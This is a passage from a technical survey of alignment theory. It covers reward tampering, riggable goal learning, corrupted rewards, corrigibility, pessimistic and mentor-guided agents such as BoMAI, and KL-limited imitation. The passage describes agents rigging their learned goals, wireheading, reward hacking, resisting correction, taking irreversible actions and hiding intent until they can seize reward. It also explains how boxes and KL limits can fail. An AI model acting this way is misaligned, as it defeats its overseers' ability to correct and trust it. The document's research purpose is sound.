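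An agent can still learn the wrong goal from an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse the goal, so that it plays the same colour but aims for the other to win. Whether or not it does this, the goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. The agent will reverse the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

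Rigging can also lead an agent to accept a certain loss of reward, whichever goal is right, to make the easier goal its own. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both utility functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets $10-1=9$ under the banker's function instead of 1 under the doctor's. Yet asking the father would have been better under both functions, giving 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this never happens with an unriggable process, and that it happens with every riggable process under some relabelling of the goals.

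One experiment trained agents on a small grid containing money, a stethoscope and the two parents. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct. The experiment compared an ordinary learner with one that pursued whatever goal the mother would have named if the agent had followed a fixed default policy of going to her.

| What the parents will say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true score | Score of the other learner |
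|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Never asks, and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, not known in advance | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The default policy makes the learning process uninfluenceable, because nothing the agent does can change what would have happened under that policy. A designer could similarly tell an agent to pursue the goal that people would have written down in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could write down a goal itself, but doing so would give it no evidence about what people would have written.

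This protection makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent.

### When the agent cannot tell which evidence is corrupt

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process has no motive to forge evidence, but some of its evidence may still be false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives every state a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

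If the reward in every state might be corrupt in any way, no agent can do well. The robot can suspect that the shower's reward is corrupt, but it has equal reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann later applied this regret theorem to human preferences.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the agent move between all states and stay wherever it likes, and ensuring that many states have high true rewards. Even so, in some problems a Bayesian agent that treats rewards only as evidence does almost as badly as possible, just like an ordinary reward maximiser. It settles on the observed reward that best indicates a high true reward, and a corrupt state may produce that observed reward.

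The difficulty arises because each state gives evidence only about its own reward. Suppose at most one of two states is corrupt, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. But if each state also gives evidence about the other's reward, and the evidence from both states indicates 0 and 1, those must be the true rewards, because the evidence could be false only if both states were corrupt.

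Suppose that at most $q$ states are corrupt. If the agent can learn about every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states, its average regret falls to zero. Learning from stories might meet this condition because stories can describe distant situations. Learning from a person's evaluations might also meet it, because the person can evaluate situations while the agent is back in a safe laboratory. Inverse reinforcement learning often doesn't, because a person's action mainly provides evidence about states that person could soon reach.

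Without such cross-checks, an agent can limit its losses by choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a small grid with one corrupt tile, an ordinary learner observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average reward was 0.01. The randomised agents had true average rewards between 0.67 and 0.77. The method relies on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, and a capable agent might be able to create many corrupt ones.

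### Designs against tampering and what they cost

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) compare designs using cause-and-effect diagrams. An agent has an incentive to tamper with something if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward, without passing through one of its later actions. Each design removes such a chain.

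The running example is a robot that moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area. It can ask an expert, who correctly reports which of the two the user wants, or a fool, who approves of both. A robot that believes whatever it hears will usually prefer to ask the fool and deliver everything.

| Design | Why tampering does not pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the future by the present reward function, expecting it to change | A new function will not raise the present score | The agent resists correction and avoids feedback |
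| Judge the future by the present reward function, and plan as if it will never change | The agent ignores the effects of a change | It accepts correction but does not protect its ability to receive it |
| Infer the user's fixed reward function by Bayes' rule | Forged feedback carries no information | The designer must correctly describe how likely each kind of feedback is, including after tampering |
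| Use the feedback that a safe policy would have produced | The agent cannot change what would have happened | It needs a safe policy and an accurate model of events that never took place |
| Reward believed states instead of observations | A false image does not change the state | The designer must find the right concepts in the agent's model |

In a version of the example where the expert and the fool chase the robot, a robot that expects its reward function to change runs away from both. A robot that ignores such changes doesn't run, but it may do something irreversible. Suppose it can start a diamond-making process that no one can stop. Even if it predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will later try to correct it, it starts the process because its present reward function assigns value to every diamond.

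Bayesian inference about the user's goal works better here, since the agent expects to learn more and so has a reason to preserve its options. Assistance games use this design. But the agent never observes the true goal, so it can't learn from data how feedback depends on that goal, and the designer has to supply a rule for this. If the rule gives equal weight to a fool and an expert, the agent may ask both and average their answers. Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the rule, so that people can correct it.

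The agents in the table also have no reason to deceive themselves about the world, because they choose actions by what they now believe will happen, not by what they would believe afterwards.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function makes a reward-maximising agent safely accept shutdown and correction in all worlds of a certain kind. These worlds have an off switch, an action that permanently replaces all rewards with a very high constant, and catastrophic states that still produce positive rewards.

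Nayebi's solution uses five utilities, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task, and weights them so that safety comes before the task. In a one-round game, the best policy is always to wait for a person's approval. If the agent's learning of the utilities and its planning are imperfect, the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the combined error. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents.

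The one-round bound for learned utilities assumes that the total error is small for every possible history, including histories in which the agent has deceived someone or damaged the switch. Designers would have little safe data about those histories. Nayebi accepts that the remaining risk lies in the quality of the data and evaluation.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a practical version of an agent that judges the future by its current values. The agent learns a model of rewards and an estimate of long-term value. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies' behaviour using its current estimates and keeps the experience only if learning from it would not lower the score.

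In one task, the agent should push a box upwards, but a button gives an extra reward of 5. An ordinary learner keeps pressing the button and moves the box down. The new agent predicts that learning from the button would make it push the box less, so it discards the experience. Across seven tasks, it avoided such behaviour and performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

Not all of these tasks involve tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) follows the usual distinction in reserving "wireheading" for interference with how rewards are measured, as opposed to exploiting a badly chosen reward. The box task is the second kind of problem. In a task closer to the delusion box, a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered. The method worked there only because Opryshko and colleagues gave the agent a model of the world that the bucket could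 not distort.

The method also needs some initial experience free of exploits. In the box task, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough, but without any, the agent did no better than an ordinary learner. If the initial estimates favour an exploit, the agent will protect that exploit. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model after the initial training worked just as well.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates of true return are always off by at most $\varepsilon$, it will reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. This guarantee applies to one decision at a time, so many small losses could still add up.

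### What would settle whether a learner stays honest

A theorem for many steps would have to bound how far a series of small forgeries can move the agent's beliefs about its goal, and allow for beliefs that are only roughly consistent. Everitt and Hutter ask whether two Solomonoff-style priors, one over environments and one over utility functions, could be consistent enough for their result to hold. The corrupted-reward theorem shows that no agent can succeed without some assumption about which evidence to trust, so a useful theorem would establish how much trusted evidence is enough.

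An experiment could use an agent that learns the dynamics and the goal together and has to discover that tampering is possible. The studies above used easier tasks. Opryshko and colleagues, for instance, used the true dynamics to score behaviour in all their main experiments, and replaced them with a learned model only in the box task. Researchers could hold the amount of trusted evidence fixed while giving the agent more computation and longer tasks. If the agent tampered more as it became better at planning, the safeguards would depend on it planning poorly.

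Good behaviour in such a test might still be misleading. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that expects to seize its reward later has a reason to avoid suspicion until then. Researchers would also need to examine plans the agent has not carried out. This would be easier with an agent that has explicit distributions like $B$ and $C$, because researchers could check what evidence it expects from each plan and what it would then believe about its goal.

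## What happens when the agent's beliefs are only approximately right

An agent that predicts badly can do harm even if it has the right goal. Bayesian updating corrects many errors as data arrive, but it doesn't correct a false belief that the agent never tests. It also can't lead the agent to the truth if none of the agent's hypotheses is true. And an agent that searches for the best plan tends to choose plans whose value it overestimates most.

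### A prior that data never corrects

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy $\pi$. They start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and add an environment $\nu$. This environment behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

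$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so AIXI still has a grain of truth. But $\nu$ now has a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ only $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects less than $\varepsilon$ from deviating. It therefore follows $\pi$ whenever it expects a return above $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

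Suppose $\pi$ always presses a left button, which gives a reward of 0.1, while a right button would give a reward of 1. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that pressing right leads to hell. It values pressing right at less than 0.01 and pressing left at 0.1, so it presses left forever.

More data do not help as long as the agent presses left, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The agent could tell them apart only by pressing right.

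Leike and Hutter deliberately constructed this bad prior, but a designer can't easily exclude it by insisting on a simple universal machine. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one. A designer could reject machines that are hard to describe on some reference machine, but would then have to justify the choice of reference machine.

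The construction does not always work. An agent that cares only about its next reward may ignore the threat of a permanent hell. If all the hypotheses are Markov and ergodic, none of them contains such a hell. In that case, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead eventually acts optimally.

The theorem is about rewards, but a value learner could have a similar problem. One of its candidate utility functions might agree with the right one until the agent departs from its routine, then give every later history a value of 0. The agent could never rule this function out just by following its routine. A person could still give it evidence against the function by saying that departing is fine, as long as the designer's rule for evidence makes that statement less likely under the bad function than under the right one.

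### Why trying everything is unsafe

A designer could force the agent to explore. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that adds exploration to AIXI. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero, whichever universal machine the designer picks. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to lose a great deal of value or be extremely dangerous.

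Like AIQI's guarantee, this one doesn't count value the agent has already lost. An agent can therefore satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad. Cohen and Hutter (2020) note in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that traps also make it impossible to bound regret in general environments, since regret counts the value the agent has lost for good.

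Even small risks add up. If each of 100 untried actions has a 1% chance of leading to a trap, an agent that tries them all has a 63% chance of ending up in one.

Trial and error is just as dangerous for learning utilities. Suppose an agent tidying a room is unsure whether a pile of old letters matters to the owner. It could throw them away and learn the right utility function from the owner's reaction, but the letters would be gone. It could also lose its source of evidence, for example by frightening the owner into never speaking honestly to it again. Asking first avoids both problems, but only if the agent already suspects that the letters might matter.

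### When the world contains the agent

AIXI considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains AIXI itself or another AIXI. An agent on a real computer has a similar problem, because it runs many hypotheses and cannot include a full copy of itself in each one.

If all of an agent's hypotheses are false, updating can still make it confident in one of them. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 10% of the time or 80% of the time, and gives them equal weight. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the agent considers 80% about three trillion times as likely as 10%. Further tosses will make it even more certain.

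Adding the missing hypothesis does not always solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes two players who are unsure of each other's strategies. If the second player adds the first player's actual strategy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and so may its best strategy. The first player then has to add this new strategy, which may change the first player's best strategy, and so on. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to mixtures of those strategies. Finding a large set of this kind is the grain-of-truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993.

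Small solutions are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Say both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. One solution is a set of strategies that each cooperate until some step, or until the other player defects, and then defect. A player that expects the other to start defecting at step 50 does best by starting at step 49, and that strategy is also in the set. But these players could not learn anything about an opponent who behaves differently.

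*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* solves the problem for a set that includes every computable strategy. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$, answers no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if it equals $p$. The program being asked about can also query the oracle.

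The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either answer, given with certainty, would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

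With such an oracle, players can predict one another without simulating one another forever. If Bayesian players know the rules of a repeated game, their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. This also holds in unknown games if the players use Thompson sampling, where each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true.

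All the players must share the same oracle. It is limit-computable, so a computer could approximate it, but no one could tell when the approximation had become good enough.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) makes the agent part of the world it predicts. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that outputs both the agent's actions and its percepts, whereas a hypothesis in AIXI takes actions as input and outputs percepts. Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but keeps those predictions separate from its beliefs about the environment. An embedded agent can instead treat its own action as evidence about the world.

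Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program that it thinks will make the same choice with probability $p$. It expects $2p$ if it cooperates and $p+3(1-p)$ if it defects, so it cooperates if $p$ is above 3/4. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always defects. Philosophers disagree about which is rational, since the agent's choice does not cause the other program's choice. An agent that overestimates $p$ will also cooperate with opponents who exploit it.

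A preference for short programs encourages this kind of reasoning. A program that describes a universe with two similar agents can reuse much of the same code for both, so it is shorter than one that describes a universe with two unrelated agents.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers two ways to give such agents a grain of truth. One uses reflective oracles, which must divide up the missing probability when a program never produces an output, and may do so arbitrarily. The other uses a new oracle called the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the predictions of a universal mixture whose programs consult the oracle. This oracle leaves the missing probability out, as Solomonoff's method does. But all the agents must have the same prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so the agents can plan only a fixed number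 of steps ahead.

If the grain of truth condition holds, the agents' predictions of what will actually happen converge to the truth. Each agent's policy becomes approximately the best response to its own beliefs, but its beliefs about actions it never takes may still be wrong.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Estimates that are right on average can still mislead an agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate. Suppose an agent has a familiar plan that it correctly values at 0.6 and ten unfamiliar plans that are worth 0.5 each. Its estimate for each unfamiliar plan is independently either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. The chance that at least one of the ten estimates is 0.7 is 1,023 in 1,024. The agent will then choose a plan with that estimate, expecting 0.7 and getting 0.5. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

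An exact Bayesian agent would avoid this. If it knew that unfamiliar plans were worth 0.5 and that its estimates were noisy, it would value every such plan at 0.5 and choose the familiar one. The problem arises when the agent treats a rough estimate as an exact expected utility.

Whether more searching helps or hurts depends on the kind of errors the agent makes. Suppose the true utilities of many plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the agent's estimates independently follow the same curve. On average, half of the best-looking plan's apparent utility is real. Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 also has a hidden flaw that raises its estimate by a random amount between 100 and 1,000.

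| Plans the agent compares | Estimate of the chosen plan, no flaws | Its true utility, no flaws | True utility of the chosen plan, with rare flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | Close to 0 |

If an agent makes only small errors in estimating the value of its plans, comparing more plans still leads to better results, although the plan it chooses tends to do worse than the agent expected, however many it compares. The danger is greater if the agent also vastly overestimates about one plan in 10,000. An agent that compares 1,000 plans will probably not find one of these, but an agent that compares a million will find about 100 and choose one mainly because of the size of its error.

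*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) cites related experiments in which Leo Gao and colleagues optimised a policy for a simple proxy reward that closely matched a "real" reward on ordinary behaviour. As the policy moved further from that behaviour, the real reward roughly followed an upside-down parabola, so past some point further optimisation reduced it.

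### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that protects itself against errors in its beliefs by assuming the worst. It takes its most probable world-models, in order, until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its total belief. It then considers the policy with the best worst case among these models:

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V_\nu^\pi.$$

Since pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can also let a mentor choose its next action. To decide whether to defer, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value in the sampled world would exceed the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

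Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that the agent's models are complex enough to detect. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

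Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$, and $c_E$ is the relative weight of an environment $\mu_E$ that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. Until $E$ happens, no data can lower the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to $\mu$. So if $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the models the agent considers, and the worst-case value of causing $E$ is 0.

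This is the same mechanism that made the dogmatic prior so harmful. The agent keeps to its habits because it believes that departing from them could lead to hell, so it never tests that belief. Here, though, a mentor can show it better habits.

The designer doesn't have to describe the catastrophe, or even recognise it. But the required caution can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ is 1/100 and $c_E$ is 1/1,000, then to keep the risk below 1% the agent must consider models covering all but one ten-millionth of its belief. Letting the mentor act for a while first would help, because it would probably raise the weight of the true environment.

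The theorem also applies to good unprecedented events, such as the first cure for a disease, so a very pessimistic agent might leave these to its mentor as well. It can still outperform the mentor in ordinary ways. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The performance results don't show how long learning takes, and no computer could run the agent with a broad set of models.

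### An AIXI variant that relies on a mentor less and less

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that works in separate episodes. At the start of each episode, it either plans with its single most probable world-model or lets a human mentor choose every action until the episode ends. The probability that it hands over control is proportional to how much it expects to learn from doing so, capped at 1.

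BoMAI begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn. If $p_i$ is the probability of handing over episode $i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i p_i^2\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,H}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}.$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how readily the agent hands control to the mentor, and $H$ is the entropy of the agent's prior, which measures its initial uncertainty. The weights are those of the mentor's true policy $\pi^h$ and the true environment $\mu$. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

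The bound can be loose. With $\eta=1$, $H=10$ and both weights equal to 1/100, the sum is at most 100,000. This would still allow an expected ten million episodes in which the probability of handing over is above 10%.

The mentor makes exploration safer, but only if the mentor can recognise traps. To remove BoMAI's incentive to seek power, Cohen and colleagues put its computer in a sealed room with an operator. The episode ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect the rewards it cares about. The agent still has to learn this, and the proof that it does needs a further assumption about its world-models. Its hypotheses must also include the true world and the mentor's true policy, which makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice.

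### Staying close to a trusted policy

Companies that train language models with rewards usually penalise the model for moving too far from a base policy that imitates human text. They usually measure this distance with the KL divergence. If the new policy always behaves in a way that has probability $q$ under the base policy, the distance is $\ln(1/q)$ nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows behaviour that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base policy, but never behaviour that has probability zero.

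Cohen and colleagues show that this limit offers little protection if the base policy is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator can't be sure what the person would do, so it has to give some probability to actions the person would never take. An agent that maximises an imperfect goal can then choose those actions.

Their theorem covers any utility function $U$ over histories. Suppose that something unprecedented, $E$, has just happened after history $h$. For any value $v$ below the maximum the agent could expect, some policy is worth more than $v$ and stays within about

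$$d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))$$

bits of the imitator, where $d$ is a small constant and $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the mixture gave to the history. The proof modifies each hypothesis about the person so that they pursue $U$ after $E$. Describing this change takes only as many bits as the formula says, and no past data can rule it out. Once the agent starts to behave this way, the imitator expects more of the same, so the agent pays most of the cost only once.

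More training data hardly helps, because as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher whose reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies were. The base policy was the original Mixtral, and the limit was 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then usually said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Another model compared the transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

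This result supports the claim that a small limit lets an agent settle into simple behaviour that no person would show. It doesn't test the whole theorem, because silence was simple for reasons other than being optimal, and Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian imitator.

A pessimistic imitator would be a better anchor. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose three equally likely models assign an action probabilities of 0.20, 0.01 and 0. An ordinary Bayesian imitator assigns it 0.07, so a policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of only about 2.7 nats from the imitator. The pessimistic imitator assigns it 0, which makes the divergence infinite, so no finite limit on KL divergence allows the action.

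If the true model of the person stays in the plausible set, any policy close to the pessimistic imitator is at least as close to the person as it is to the imitator. The designer can make the true model as likely to stay in the set as they want by keeping more models. The probability that the agent asks for help also falls to zero over time. However, no one knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, the agent may sometimes be unable to act without help, and staying close to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass people.

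### Planning with sets of beliefs

All these guarantees require the truth to be among the hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism relaxes this condition. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it counts as correct if the set contains the true distribution. A hypothesis can therefore describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

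If the agent gives the sets $C_1,C_2,\dots$ weights of $w_1,w_2,\dots$, it chooses

$$\arg\max_\pi\sum_i w_i\min_{p\in C_i}\mathbb{E}_p^\pi[U].$$

It takes the worst case within each set and averages across the sets. This minimum is the rule that Wyeth and Hutter obtained from the Choquet integral.

Suppose an agent guesses a sequence of bits, earning 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and 0.6 for passing. Every second bit is 0, and the others come from a process too complex for the agent to model. One of the agent's sets contains every distribution in which every second bit is 0. Once the agent has learned to rely on this set, it guesses 0 on every second bit and passes on the others, earning an average of 0.8 per bit. An ordinary Bayesian agent might have no correct hypothesis about the whole sequence and no guarantee of earning this average.

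This approach can make the agent miss opportunities. If the other bits were always 1, the agent could earn 1 at every step, but it would keep passing unless it also had a narrower set that described this pattern. Updating is also harder, because an agent that simply applied Bayes' rule to every distribution in a set might abandon a plan it had judged best at the start. The agent therefore also tracks what the plan would have earned in futures that did not happen.

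If a collection of sets is learnable, the agent eventually does nearly as well as the best worst-case result for the set that contains the truth. Traps can make a collection unlearnable, as they can for ordinary Bayesian agents. Cohen and Hutter mention that Kosoy proved a regret bound in 2019 for worlds with traps, but the bound requires an expert mentor and a finite list of models that includes the true one.

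### Which guarantees cover a learned goal

The results on dogmatic priors, reflective oracles, embedded agents, pessimistic agents and BoMAI all concern rewards. Infra-Bayesian planning allows other utility functions, but the designer has to supply them.

The theorem about Bayesian imitators applies to learned goals if a program can compute the value learner's average over its pool of utility functions, because that average is itself a utility function over histories. The bound depends on the length of the program that learns the goal, which may be short even if human values are complicated.

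Pessimism would not extend straightforwardly to learned utilities, because behaviour alone cannot distinguish a reward function $R$ from $-R$. If an agent considered both, an action worth 1 under $R$ would be worth −1 in the worst case, while doing nothing might be worth 0 under both. The agent would then do nothing, even when it could help. To avoid this, the designer would have to rule out the reversed goals by assumption. The agent would also need a mentor whose actions or answers were good evidence about the remaining goals.

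### How much error a maximiser can tolerate

A maximiser can cope with small errors if they are small for every plan. Suppose the estimated utility $\hat U$ of each plan is within $\varepsilon$ of its true utility $U$. If $\hat p$ is the plan with the highest estimate and $p^*$ is the best plan, then

$$U(\hat p)\ge\hat U(\hat p)-\varepsilon\ge\hat U(p^*)-\varepsilon\ge U(p^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

The agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however many plans it compares.

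Errors about dynamics and utilities add up. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the agent's utility for every history is off by at most 0.05, and that its probabilities for what happens next are off by at most 0.001 at each step. Over 100 steps, the errors in the dynamics can change a plan's expected utility by up to 0.1. Adding the error in the utility function brings the total to as much as 0.15 for each plan, so the agent could lose up to 0.3 in expected utility by choosing the wrong plan.

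A small average error in the agent's estimates of its plans' values does not guarantee that it will choose a good plan. If it values one plan in a million at 1 when that plan is worth 0, and values the rest correctly, its average error is only one in a million. But an agent that searches every plan may choose that one. Training usually controls only the average error. A theorem showing how much error is safe would have to bound the errors for the plans that the search selects, using data that the agent can collect without falling into traps.

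To measure this directly, researchers could build a simulated world with a known utility function and let an agent learn both the dynamics and the utilities from limited data. They could then increase the number of plans it compares and record the true utility of the one it chooses. If this utility peaked and then fell, they could check whether more data moved the peak far enough to keep up with better search. If the peak didn't move far enough, designers would have to limit the search or make the agent more pessimistic as it became more capable. The simulated world should include irreversible mistakes and people whose behaviour depends on the agent, because an agent might tolerate much larger errors without them.
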